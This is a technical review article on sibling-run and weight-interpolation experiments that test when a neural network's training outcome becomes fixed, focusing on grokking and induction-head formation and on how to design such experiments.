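# Sibling-run and interpolation experiments around grokking and induction-head formation

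## Checkpoints, sibling runs and two well-known transitions

A sibling-run experiment copies a neural network partway through training, trains the copies separately, and compares the resulting networks. Its main use is to find when the outcome of training is settled. If copies made at step 1,000 end up much the same regardless of the order of the remaining data, the outcome was settled by then; if not, it was still open. The best-known experiments of this kind used image classifiers and mostly found that the outcome was settled early. Some networks, however, change abruptly much later. For example, a network can fit its training examples perfectly but do no better than guessing on new ones for thousands of steps, then fairly suddenly get those right too. It is not obvious whether the outcome of such a late change is also settled early.

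### Weights, loss and noise

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Listed in a fixed order, the weights are the coordinates of a single point in a space with one dimension per weight. ResNet-20, a small image classifier that comes up often in this literature, has about 274,000 weights, so each possible setting of them is a point in a 274,000-dimensional space. Distances and straight lines work there much as they do on paper, and these experiments use little other geometry.

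The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are on some set of examples. Every point in weight space has a loss, which is why researchers talk about a landscape with valleys and ridges. Each set of examples has its own landscape, so the same weights can lie deep in a valley of the training loss and high up on the test loss, which is computed on examples held out of training. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) uses the term low-loss region for the set of all weight settings whose loss falls below a chosen threshold.

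Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small batch of examples, and the program reshuffles the examples for each pass through the data (an epoch). Image classifiers often also train on randomly altered copies of the pictures (data augmentation). The randomness of batch order and augmentation together is called SGD noise, which Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) varied in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Two runs that start from identical weights under different SGD noise follow different paths. Much of the work on grokking uses the whole training set at every step. These full-batch runs have no SGD noise, so experimenters have to vary something else.

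### Copying a run and testing the line

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run at some step. Continuing the run exactly requires the weights, the optimizer state, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. Common optimizers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients, which affect the size and direction of the next step. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, save all of this before they branch a run. A copy restored in full and left alone should retrace the original path, apart from small irregularities in how GPUs compute. If a copy with one deliberate change diverges, the experimenter can attribute the divergence to that change, whereas restarting the optimizer would introduce a second possible cause.

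The parent run is the run that supplies the checkpoint, and the branch point is the step at which the experimenter copies it. Sibling runs are two or more continuations from one branch point that differ in one controlled factor. In the version that Frankle and colleagues introduced, that factor is SGD noise. They train a network for some number of steps, make two copies, train both to the end with different data orders and augmentations, and compare them. Repeating this from many branch points shows the point in training after which the noise no longer makes a difference. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead give both copies identical noise and slightly change the weights of one copy at the branch point. This separates the sensitivity of the training process from the effect of the noise.

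Siblings almost never end with identical weights, so comparing them requires some criterion for "the same outcome". The usual criterion is based on the loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights. The midpoint of this line is a new network in which each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two siblings. If a weight is 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.4 at the midpoint. Mixing the weights in other proportions, such as a tenth of one and nine tenths of the other, gives the other points on the line. Researchers run each mixture on the data without training it and record its loss. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) introduced the technique, but it used the line from a network's random starting weights to its trained ones and did not compare siblings.

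If the loss stays about as low along the straight line between two networks' weights, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and one can treat them as lying in the same region. If the loss climbs, the largest rise above a stated baseline is the barrier. A checkpoint is stable to SGD noise if sibling runs branched from it and trained with different SGD noise end up linearly connected. The earliest such checkpoint is the run's stability point.

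Two networks trained from separate random starts normally fail this test, even when they are equally accurate. Failure is limited evidence of a difference, because reordering the neurons inside a network moves it to a distant point in weight space without changing its behaviour. A barrier can therefore separate two networks that compute exactly the same thing. There may also be a curved path of low loss between two networks when the straight path has a barrier. Tian and colleagues found such curved paths between independently trained networks in the standard grokking task, with accuracy above 99.85% all along the path.

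### Grokking

Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training set, fails on unseen examples for a long time, and then learns to handle them. The standard example is addition modulo a prime. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the prime 113. Sums wrap around, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. A random guess is right less than 1% of the time.

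Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%. The period between these two rises is the plateau.

The weights keep moving during the plateau for two reasons. The loss can still fall after accuracy reaches 100%, because the network can become more confident in answers it already gets right. In this setting, weight decay also steadily pulls every weight towards zero. Nanda and colleagues did not see grokking without this kind of regularisation.

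Tian and colleagues picture the training pairs as defining one low-loss region and the held-out pairs as defining another, with only partial overlap between the two. A grokking run first enters the part of the training region outside the overlap, which amounts to memorising, and later drifts into the overlap. The picture is schematic, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that grokking should depend on how the data are split. They confirmed this by always putting a pair and its mirror image (3 + 5 and 5 + 3) on the same side of the split. Test accuracy then never rose, although the model, the optimizer and the size of the training set were unchanged.

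The new mechanism also starts to form before test accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that their network ends up using, which treats the numbers as rotations around a circle, and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. They found that it builds up gradually during the plateau, and that the sudden rise comes afterwards, while weight decay is removing what remains of the memorised answers. In a different toy task, Google PAIR, a research group at Google, likewise found that most weights moved smoothly from one solution to the other. So a branch point well before the visible jump may still come after the internal change has begun, which will complicate most of the experiments on grokking.

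### Induction heads

The other transition happens in language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. An attention head is a component that carries information forward from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the sequence and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where induction heads favour "sat" as the next word. The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it cannot come from a memorised table of word pairs.

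In small models, at least, induction relies on two attention heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "sat" carries the label "came after cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head attends to the token with that label, "sat", and copies it. One-layer models cannot chain two heads like this, and ordinary ones do not form induction heads.

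Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appear abruptly, in a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Over the same window, the models become much better at using long contexts. The gap between their loss on the 50th token of a passage and their lower loss on the 500th grows from under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4, then stays there. The change is visible as a small bump in the overall training loss, the only one in a curve that otherwise falls at a steadily slowing rate.

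In large models, induction heads form early, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three openly released language models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, and found that induction circuits formed within about the first 2% of training in each. Calling this transition "late" is therefore useful only if it means late relative to a run's own stability point. There is also little reason to assume that findings about grokking apply to induction-head formation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of networks, point out that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking transfer to large-scale language-model training, which differs in data size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data.

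### Early commitment

Early commitment is the hypothesis that the linearly connected region a run ends in is fixed early in training. Frankle and colleagues proposed it after finding that standard image classifiers become stable to SGD noise within roughly the first fifth of training, and some much sooner. From that point, they wrote, "the outcome of optimization is determined to a linearly connected region". Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) made the strongest statement of the hypothesis in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, which says that a chaotic first two or three epochs determine which of these regions, which they call basins, the run will end in. *Model Merging* (2026), a text on combining trained networks, restates the hypothesis in nearly the same terms.

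The hypothesis concerns the region where a run ends up and leaves open exactly where in that region it stops. It does not imply that learning is over, and Fort and colleagues saw their networks' internal features keep changing long after the basin was settled. It also applies only to noise of ordinary size. Kwok and colleagues could still push apart copies of networks that were stable to SGD noise by perturbing the weights strongly enough. Finally, it depends on the horizon, the step or event at which the experimenter stops the siblings and compares them. Siblings that agree at one horizon could in principle diverge before a later one.

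In grokking, a network's behaviour on new data and its internal mechanism have yet to change when it finishes memorising its training set. The run looks finished at that point, so an experimenter who compared siblings then might well conclude that the outcome was settled. Perhaps the run had committed long before to a region that contains the generalising solution, and the plateau in test accuracy is just the time it takes to get there. Or perhaps several generalising solutions are still reachable after memorisation, and small differences late in the plateau decide between them. Experiments on the image classifiers cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the classifiers' test accuracy rises together with their training accuracy, with almost no plateau.

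A run's outcome may also be settled at several points rather than one. *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a paper on how the order of training data steers a network, distinguishes a single critical period at the start of training from separate critical periods for each feature, spread over the whole run. If each feature has its own critical period, an early stability point would hold only for the features that had formed by then, and induction heads or a modular-addition algorithm would each have their own sensitive period. The paper's experiment cannot tell the two possibilities apart, because its network learns only one representation, early in training.

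### Two kinds of comparison

The straight-line test applies to any two points in weight space, and work on transitions uses it on two different pairs. Comparing sibling runs with each other tests whether the outcome was already fixed at the branch point. Comparing one run before and after the transition tests whether a ridge lies between the two states. The second result doesn't determine the first, because there can be a ridge even if the outcome was already fixed at the branch point, or no ridge even if it was still open.

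In VGG-16, another image classifier, Frankle and colleagues found that sibling runs were linearly connected if they branched from about step 1,000 onward, out of some 63,000 steps. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (Frankle, 2020) interpolates linearly between a single VGG-16 run's weights at various steps and that run's final weights, and finds a barrier until about step 8,000. So for several thousand steps, a barrier still separated the run from the region where it would end, even though that region was already settled. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the two studies measure barriers slightly differently and the first tolerates a small rise in error. For ResNet-20 there is no gap, since both changes occur near step 2,000.

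Siblings that branch during the plateau and end with a barrier between them would count against early commitment, at least for that run. A barrier between a memorising checkpoint and a generalising one would not refute it.

The opposite mismatch occurs at the start of training. On the line from VGG-16's random initial weights to its trained weights, the loss stays high most of the way and then drops, with no real barrier. Yet two siblings branched from those initial weights end up so far apart that mixtures of their weights do no better than random guessing. The lack of a barrier means little here, because an untrained network's loss is so high that it has hardly any room to rise. A checkpoint from the grokking plateau has the same problem on the test data, where its loss is high, but not on the training data, where its loss is already low.

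## What the timing of stability implies for later transitions

The evidence that training outcomes are determined early in training comes almost entirely from image classifiers. How far it applies to grokking or induction heads depends on what the experimenters varied, how long they trained the sibling runs and which loss they measured.

### How early networks become stable

Frankle and colleagues call their sibling-run procedure instability analysis. For siblings branched at step k, they test 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two final sets of weights. The instability of step k is the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two endpoints. They average this over nine pairs, three from each of three random initialisations. A step counts as stable if its instability is less than 2 percentage points. This margin allows for measurement noise and matches the small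 rises in error that earlier researchers had found on curved paths between networks.

Only their smallest network, a LeNet for handwritten digits, was stable from initialisation. The others became stable at these points, judged by test error:

| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
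| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photos, 1,000 classes) | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Even in the original experiments, the stability point of the two ImageNet networks depended on whether it was measured with training or test error. The table uses test error. On training error, ResNet-50 became stable later than the table shows, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any branch point that Frankle and colleagues tried. This dependence could be much larger in grokking, where training and test loss diverge for thousands of steps.

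Copies made later have less training left in which to drift apart, and copies made at the very last step are trivially connected, so shorter training alone might explain the later copies' stability. Frankle and colleagues checked this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every copy for the full length of a run, whatever its branch point, with the learning-rate schedule restarted. Instability was indistinguishable from that in the original experiment, so shorter training does not explain the result in those two networks.

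*Linear Mode Connectivity in Branching SGD Trajectories* (Shapira) separates the two quantities more fully by varying both the number of shared steps before the split and the number of independent steps after it. Shapira saves a checkpoint of the parent run at every epoch, trains one new copy from a given branch point, and compares it with the parent at each later epoch, so one extra run gives the barrier at many horizons. When the copies shared few steps, the barrier grew as they trained on. Past a certain number of shared steps, it stayed low however long they trained, although their weights and predictions kept moving apart. On CIFAR-10, two copies of a network with about 50% accuracy both reached around 70% and were still linearly connected. These were small networks trained briefly, and Shapira repeated the procedure only twice, but the result shows that siblings can be connected and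 still improve substantially.

### A single small change

SGD noise differs between siblings at every step after the branch point, so when they diverge, it is hard to tell whether the network was sensitive at the moment of branching or thousands of small differences added up. Kwok and colleagues avoid this problem by giving both copies identical noise and changing the weights of one copy, once. They confirmed that two unchanged copies stay identical. The change is either random or in the direction of the gradient from one extra batch, and they express its size as a fraction of the size of the initial weights.

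In ResNet-20 at initialisation, changing a single weight produced a barrier at the end of training, even though the change was smaller than the irregularities that ordinary GPU arithmetic introduces. The same tiny perturbations caused much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through training, only a perturbation about 10% as large as the initial weights still produced a barrier. The barriers also seem to reflect real differences between the networks, because they did not shrink when Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as possible.

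Stability therefore comes in degrees, and it keeps increasing after the stability point. Later in training, a perturbation's direction mattered as well as its size, so results for SGD noise may not carry over to other interventions. This matters for full-batch grokking runs, where some experimenters vary weight decay instead of SGD noise. Stability also depends on the training recipe. Kwok and colleagues found that Adam, which is closely related to the optimizer used in most grokking experiments, made ResNet-20 less stable. Their main text reports lower stability with weight decay, but their appendix reports slightly higher stability.

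Kwok and colleagues scaled their perturbation to match a single step of SGD noise and found that the resulting barriers were a lower bound on those from continuing SGD noise, which Frankle's method uses. A barrier after one small change therefore implies that the run is also unstable to SGD noise, but the absence of a barrier does not imply that the run is stable.

Their most surprising results concern fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a new, narrower task. Starting from a later pretraining checkpoint generally made fine-tuning more stable for image models, but sometimes made it less stable for language models. They fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older text-understanding model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, both about whether one text supports another, the final checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Fine-tuning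 OLMo-1B, a small open language model, on school mathematics problems also became less stable with longer pretraining. They suspect that prolonged pretraining overfits the model to its original data and makes it brittle, but they did not test this.

### What still changes after the stability point

Two papers by one group examine how much a network's learning changes after it becomes insensitive to small perturbations. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) perturb VGG-16 and ResNet-20 very slightly at one step and compare the two copies at a later step. For VGG-16, they found a large barrier between the copies only when the perturbation came before about step 2,500 and the comparison came after it. Whether two copies look connected can therefore depend on when they are compared. Copies perturbed at step 500 would have looked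 connected at step 2,000 and separated later.

Zhou and colleagues also place the change at different steps from those in the table above. For ResNet-20 they place it between roughly steps 100 and 500, compared with 2,000 for Frankle and colleagues. For VGG-16 they place it at 2,500, compared with 1,000. A single tiny perturbation ought to stop mattering sooner than continuing noise, which fits the ResNet-20 result but not the VGG-16 one. Zhou and colleagues measure barriers in loss rather than error, which may account for some of the gap. Stability points from different protocols can disagree by a factor of several for the same network and dataset.

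To see what happens next, Zhou and colleagues track the tangent kernel, which records how much a small training step on one example would shift the network's output on another. It therefore describes how the network currently generalises. The kernel changes quickly at first. Afterwards it keeps changing, but its distance from any chosen reference checkpoint rises and then levels off, as if it were moving inside a narrow cone. They call this the cone effect. The movement inside the cone is useful. When they switched from ordinary training to a linearised version that freezes the kernel, the final test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, especially after step 2,000.

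The earlier workshop paper, *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. It includes a counterexample in which the kernel kept evolving throughout training with no visible division into phases, and states that the effect is not universal. Both papers cover only image classification.

A settled kernel would explain linear connectivity neatly. Let f(w) be the network's output on some input when its weights are w, and let g be the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. If g stops changing after step k, then for any later weights

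f(w) ≈ f(w_k) + g · (w − w_k).

If the gradients of a network's outputs with respect to its weights have stopped changing, the outputs are a linear function of the weights. Averaging two siblings' weights then averages their outputs, so the midpoint network behaves like a small ensemble. Ensembles normally do at least as well as their members do on average, so there is no barrier between the siblings. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) makes this argument and tests it on ResNet-20. The barrier between siblings disappeared at about the time the gradients became steadier, and the timing matched most closely for the output layer's gradients. But the gradients never stopped changing completely. In a network pretrained on another set of images, the barriers were lower and most gradients settled sooner, yet the gradients of the normalisation layers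 changed more than without pretraining. Jeffares and colleagues conclude that settling gradients "cannot fully explain" connectivity.

This limitation matters for late transitions because a network's gradients change when it builds a new internal mechanism. Constant gradients therefore cannot explain why siblings would stay connected through such a change. If siblings branched before grokking are connected after it, there must be another reason.

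### Language-model pretraining

Nobody appears to have measured a language model's stability point during pretraining by sweeping over branch points and computing barriers, but several recent studies come close in different ways.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, 32 times on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a batch and kept everything else identical to an untouched twin. They used eight random seeds and three versions of the inserted passage, one of them random characters. By the end of training, the altered models had moved away from their twins by 44% of the distance between models trained from different seeds, but the barrier between each altered model and its twin was only 3% of the barrier between seeds. Fifty steps after the insertion, the models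 that had seen a fluent passage predicted it measurably better, but this advantage was no longer detectable at the end of training.

One unusual row of text about 2% of the way into this run did not send the model to a different region. The model had seen about 52 million tokens by then, far fewer than the 2.5 billion or so at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads begin to form. The change may therefore have come before that transition, although token counts from models trained with different settings are only a rough guide. Since the change was small and made only once, the result doesn't show whether siblings with different batch orders for the remaining 9,000 steps would have stayed connected.

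In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) branched small character-level language models after different fractions of training, trained the siblings on the remaining data in different orders, and measured how much they disagreed. They defined disagreement as the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of their pooled prediction, which is zero when all the models agree. Disagreement fell as a power law in the amount of shared training. A power law has no threshold, so by this measure there is no single step at which the outcome becomes fixed. A definite stability point could still exist, because siblings inside one region can disagree, as Shapira's did, but a smooth decline in disagreement cannot by itself locate that point.

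*The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) decomposes each weight matrix into directions and the strength with which it acts along each one. In GPT-2 models and in LLaMA models of up to 2 billion parameters, the relative strengths settled early, after about 1,000 steps in the smallest model, while the weights themselves kept changing. This is weak evidence about regions, because two unrelated networks can have the same strengths along completely different directions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that the directions are more informative, since siblings whose strongest directions agree tend to be linearly connected.

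### Why later branch points inherit stability

Suppose a run is stable to SGD noise from step 2,000 when siblings are compared at step 60,000. What can we conclude about siblings branched from the same run at step 30,000?

Two siblings that branch from the parent at step 30,000 are also two continuations from step 2,000 that received the same noise for the first 28,000 steps and different noise afterwards. If every pair of continuations from step 2,000 ends up connected at step 60,000, this pair does too. The same reasoning applies to every branch point after step 2,000, on the parent run or on any of its siblings.

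The argument does not depend on whether the network learns gradually or groks between steps 30,000 and 60,000. Early stability is therefore a strong claim that is easy to refute. If one pair branches late in the plateau and ends with a real barrier, no earlier step of that run was stable in the strict sense.

This works only if the late siblings are possible continuations of the early checkpoint. Ordinary training uses each example once per epoch. If an experimenter branches halfway through an epoch and reshuffles the whole dataset, a sibling may train on some examples twice before it trains on others once, which could not happen in a normal continuation from step 2,000. Branching at the end of an epoch, or reshuffling only the examples that remain in it, avoids this problem. Restarting the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule also breaks the condition.

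The argument also needs a factor that acts continuously after the branch point, so it fails for a single perturbation. A copy perturbed at step 30,000 is not one of the copies perturbed at step 2,000, so stability to one-off changes at an early step implies nothing about a later step. Kwok and colleagues found that this kind of stability grew with training in their networks, but nothing guarantees that it will. The BERT and OLMo results do not contradict the inheritance argument either, because fine-tuning replaces the task, so a model fine-tuned from the final checkpoint is not a continuation of one fine-tuned from an earlier checkpoint.

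### Nearly every pair

Experiments test only a few pairs, so they can show at best that nearly all pairs are connected. A weaker version of the argument still holds. If each continuation from step k ends in one of several separate regions, with probability pᵢ for region i, then two independent continuations end in the same region with probability Σpᵢ².

If siblings share their noise up to a later step, each has some probability qᵢ of ending in region i given that shared noise. The qᵢ vary from one parent to another and average to pᵢ. The siblings agree with probability Σqᵢ², and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. So across many parents, late-branched siblings agree at least as often as early-branched ones. This assumes that the regions are cleanly separate, which is only approximately true of regions defined by barriers, because network A can be connected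 to B and B to C while a barrier remains between A and C.

The guarantee holds on average, but an individual parent can be an exception. Suppose 99% of runs end in the same region, and the remaining 1% reach a late fork where they are equally likely to end in that region or a different one. Independent pairs from the early step would disagree about 1% of the time. But if the parent is one of the unusual runs, siblings branched just before its fork will disagree half the time.

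If 10% of sibling pairs separated, nine independent pairs would still all be connected about 39% of the time. Ruling out a separation rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 pairs, all connected. Nine pairs are reasonable for Frankle and colleagues' question about typical behaviour, but a claim that a late transition can never separate siblings needs many more.

### How a late transition could still separate siblings

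If a run has passed the early stability test and the late siblings are proper continuations of that run, a later transition can separate those siblings only in a case the test did not cover.

The runs may have been compared before the transition occurred. Stability at step 60,000 does not imply stability at step 100,000, and the VGG-16 results of Zhou and colleagues show that a barrier can appear after an earlier comparison found none. This is easy to overlook in grokking, because a run already looks finished when the plateau begins.

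The measured loss may have missed the difference. The barrier on training examples can differ from the barrier on held-out examples, as it did for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 even without grokking. An average over many examples can also hide a skill that matters for few of them. If induction affects 2% of tokens, and the loss on those tokens is one nat higher at the midpoint between two siblings, the average loss rises by only 0.02 nats. Measuring the loss on repeated random sequences, where induction is the only way to do well, would make the same barrier obvious.

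Curvature can also keep siblings apart when the loss between them is flat. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) uses a simplified model in which a noisy run moves along the floor of a valley. The valley's sharpness at position y, meaning how steeply the loss rises on either side, is g(y). Even if the floor is perfectly level, the run drifts towards the wider parts, as though there were an extra potential of T ln g(y), where T is the strength of the noise. If the valley is four times as sharp in the middle as at the ends, the effective barrier is T ln 4, or about 1.4T. Di Carlo and colleagues also placed image classifiers partway along low-loss paths and restricted their training to the path. The networks drifted back to the nearest end, in some cases while the loss went up, and drifted faster with smaller batches.

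For siblings that shared their first k epochs, these hidden barriers persisted to larger k than the ordinary ones did. Two siblings with a low loss barrier between them are in one region by the usual definition, but noise would therefore not necessarily carry one to the other. Since the effect is proportional to the noise, it should disappear in full-batch grokking runs.

The last possibility is that the exceptions were too rare for the early test to detect, as with the one run in a hundred. In that case, the early result was right about most runs, and the siblings that separated came from an unusual parent. An experimenter can check this by repeating the late branch on several parents.

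### A late change that all siblings share

A dramatic late change does not imply that the outcome was still undecided. A simple example, loosely based on Nanda and colleagues' account of grokking, shows why.

Suppose a network's memorised answers have a strength of 10 when it finishes fitting the training set, and weight decay halves that strength every 1,000 steps. Test accuracy jumps once the strength falls below 1, after about 3,300 steps. SGD noise perturbs the other weights, which lie in a bowl-shaped valley. Two siblings branched at step 500 receive different noise, but their memorised answers fade at the same rate, so both go from guessing to near-perfect test accuracy at around step 3,300. At every point after branching, the siblings are in the same bowl and their memorised answers are equally strong, so the loss on the line between them stays low.

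The outcome in this example was settled by step 500, but the network's behaviour still changed completely afterwards. The transition is large because of where the run was already heading, and the noise did not affect that. Shapira's networks had no grokking jump, but they show the same pattern on a smaller scale, improving by 20 percentage points after the split without separating.

The example also shows how a badly chosen comparison can create a false difference. If the strength halves every 1,000 steps in one sibling and every 1,050 in the other, the second jumps about 170 steps later. At step 3,400, one network generalises and the other does not, though both are heading towards the same solution. Matched-event endpoints avoid this problem by comparing the siblings' checkpoints from when each first reaches, say, 99% test accuracy. The noise does cause the delay, which is worth reporting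 as an effect on timing.

### Predictions to fix in advance

Siblings can distinguish the three hypotheses about grokking only if they are compared after the transition, because none of the hypotheses predicts anything definite before it. Initialisation is also a poor branch point, because all three allow a barrier between siblings branched there. The useful branch points are just after the network has fitted its training set, late in the plateau, and after test accuracy has risen. For induction heads, which have no plateau, the corresponding points lie between the run's stability point and the formation of the heads, if stability comes first.

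Before looking at any results, the experimenter should choose the barrier threshold, the losses to measure (at least training and held-out), the milestone for matched-event endpoints and the number of pairs. A sibling that never reaches the milestone should count as a separate outcome, because dropping it would remove some of the strongest evidence that the outcome was not yet determined.

None of the hypotheses would explain siblings that are connected when they branch early but separated when they branch later. By the inheritance argument, this should be rare in a sound experiment. If it happens, the likely causes are a mid-epoch reshuffle, a restarted optimizer, different horizons for different branch points, or an unusual parent run. The predictions below assume that siblings differ only in their continuing SGD noise.

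| When the outcome is settled | Barrier if branched just after memorising | Barrier if branched late in the plateau | Barrier if branched after test accuracy rises | Behaviour once siblings have generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, before memorisation ends | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | All siblings generalise by the same mechanism; the time of the jump may vary |
| During the plateau | Clear in a good share of pairs | Near zero | Near zero | Siblings branched early in the plateau may differ in mechanism, or some may fail to generalise; those branched late agree |
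| At the transition itself | Clear in a good share of pairs | Clear in a good share of pairs | Near zero | Siblings may differ in mechanism, or some may fail to generalise, unless they branched after the jump |

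## Choosing branch points and what to vary between siblings

The predictions above refer to branch points "just after memorising" and "late in the plateau". Nobody can identify those moments during the run, so the experimenter has to train the parent first, find the transition, and work back to the branch points.

### Finding the transition in the parent run

Test accuracy often crosses a threshold more than once, and at high learning rates it can swing rapidly above and below the threshold. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) therefore dates grokking from the first step at which accuracy exceeds 98% for three evaluations in a row. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) requires five evaluations in a row, 100 steps apart, at or above 95%. Even this does not guarantee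 a lasting solution. All five of the paper's runs with Muon, a newer optimizer, met the criterion, but each later fell below 95% at 137 or more evaluations, and one fell to 16%.

*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) also uses a stricter rule, which counts a crossing as sustained only if every later evaluation up to epoch 50,000 stays above the threshold. The crossing date then depends on how long the run continues, since one relapse near the end would move it by thousands of epochs. Requiring only a short streak of evaluations above the threshold, and recording relapses separately, works better for placing branch points.

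When a run's accuracy drops after grokking, its later checkpoints can also be mistaken for pre-grokking ones. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, wanted only checkpoints from before grokking, but some runs dipped below 95% accuracy long after they had grokked. Selecting checkpoints by their own accuracy would have included these late ones, so Truong excluded everything after a run first reached 95%, which reclassified 47 points.

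Branching requires saved states from before the transition, but the experimenter doesn't know when the transition happens until it has passed, and saving the full state at every step takes too much storage. Truong trains each run twice. The first pass records only the loss, accuracy, weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and a digital fingerprint of the weights every 100 steps. Truong then chooses the steps to save and retrains from the same seed, writing checkpoints only at those steps. The program stops if a fingerprint differs from the one recorded in the first pass. This method requires one extra run per parent and works only if training is exactly repeatable.

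### Placing the branch points

Runs of the same task can grok at very different times. Janati and colleagues' five AdamW runs generalised at steps ranging from 4,000 to 11,700. A branch point fixed at step 5,000 would come after the transition in the fastest run and less than halfway to it in the slowest. Averaging across runs branched at the same step would blur any difference between early and late branching.

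Lin and Wang place branch points by phase. If a parent fits its training set at step t_fit and first reaches 60% test accuracy at step T, a branch point at step t has phase

φ = (t − t_fit) / (T − t_fit).

The phase is 0 when the parent has just memorised its data and 1 when test accuracy starts to climb. Suppose two parents both memorise at step 400, but one reaches 60% test accuracy at step 9,400 and the other at step 5,400. Step 5,000 is then at phase 0.51 in the first run and 0.92 in the second.

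Phase is defined only for parents that grok. The experimenter can keep the others in the study by branching them a set number of steps after memorisation. Runs at the same phase can also differ internally, because phase describes only how far a run's visible behaviour has progressed.

### What to vary

The three usual choices answer different questions.

| What differs between siblings | Possible with full-batch training? | If they separate | If they stay connected |
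|---|---|---|---|
| Batch order, from the branch point on | No | Ordinary training noise could still change the outcome | The outcome was probably settled for this parent, at this horizon |
| One small change to the weights | Yes | The run was sensitive to a change of that size and direction | Continuing noise might still separate them |
| A temporary change of weight decay | Yes | A change in regularisation could still redirect the run | Noise, or a stronger change, might still separate them |

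Only varying batch order tests early commitment as Frankle and colleagues framed it, and full-batch training has no batch order to vary. This test needs a parent trained on minibatches from the start, because switching to them at the branch point would change the training recipe as well as the noise. Truong's modular-addition runs grok with batches of 512, so this is feasible. Truong also draws each batch at random with replacement, so there are no epochs and branching never requires reshuffling partway through one.

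Kwok and colleagues used a one-off weight change, which suits full-batch runs, but its results depend on the size and direction chosen. A pulse is a temporary change in weight decay. More decay should speed up the removal of memorised answers, and less should slow it. Siblings may therefore differ mainly in when they grok, so pulse experiments need matched-event endpoints. The previous section's inheritance argument does not cover pulses or one-off weight changes.

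### Does batch order cause the delay?

If batch order alone produced the grokking delay, varying it between siblings would change the phenomenon under study, not just add noise. *The Order Is The Message* nearly claims this, reporting that data ordering "entirely" explains delayed generalisation in its experiment.

LeDoux trained a small transformer on addition modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible pairs. With a fresh shuffle every epoch, the network memorised the training pairs but had 0.30% test accuracy after 5,000 epochs. It reached 99.5% by epoch 659 with one random order repeated every epoch, and by epoch 487 with an order designed around the arithmetic. Sorting the pairs by their answers prevented learning altogether. All runs used the same data, starting weights and optimizer, so order alone can have a large effect.

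The evidence that it drives the delay in general is much weaker. LeDoux ran the reshuffled baseline with a single seed. The two repeated orders generalised in 11 of 12 runs across six seeds, so if reshuffled runs succeeded equally often, a single run would still fail about 8% of the time. Since the baseline never grokked, the experiment also can't measure how much delay the repeated orders removed. Some delay remained even with the designed order, where training accuracy reached 90% by about epoch 140 but test accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 200. LeDoux attributes this remaining delay to an unfinished general solution rather than to memorisation.

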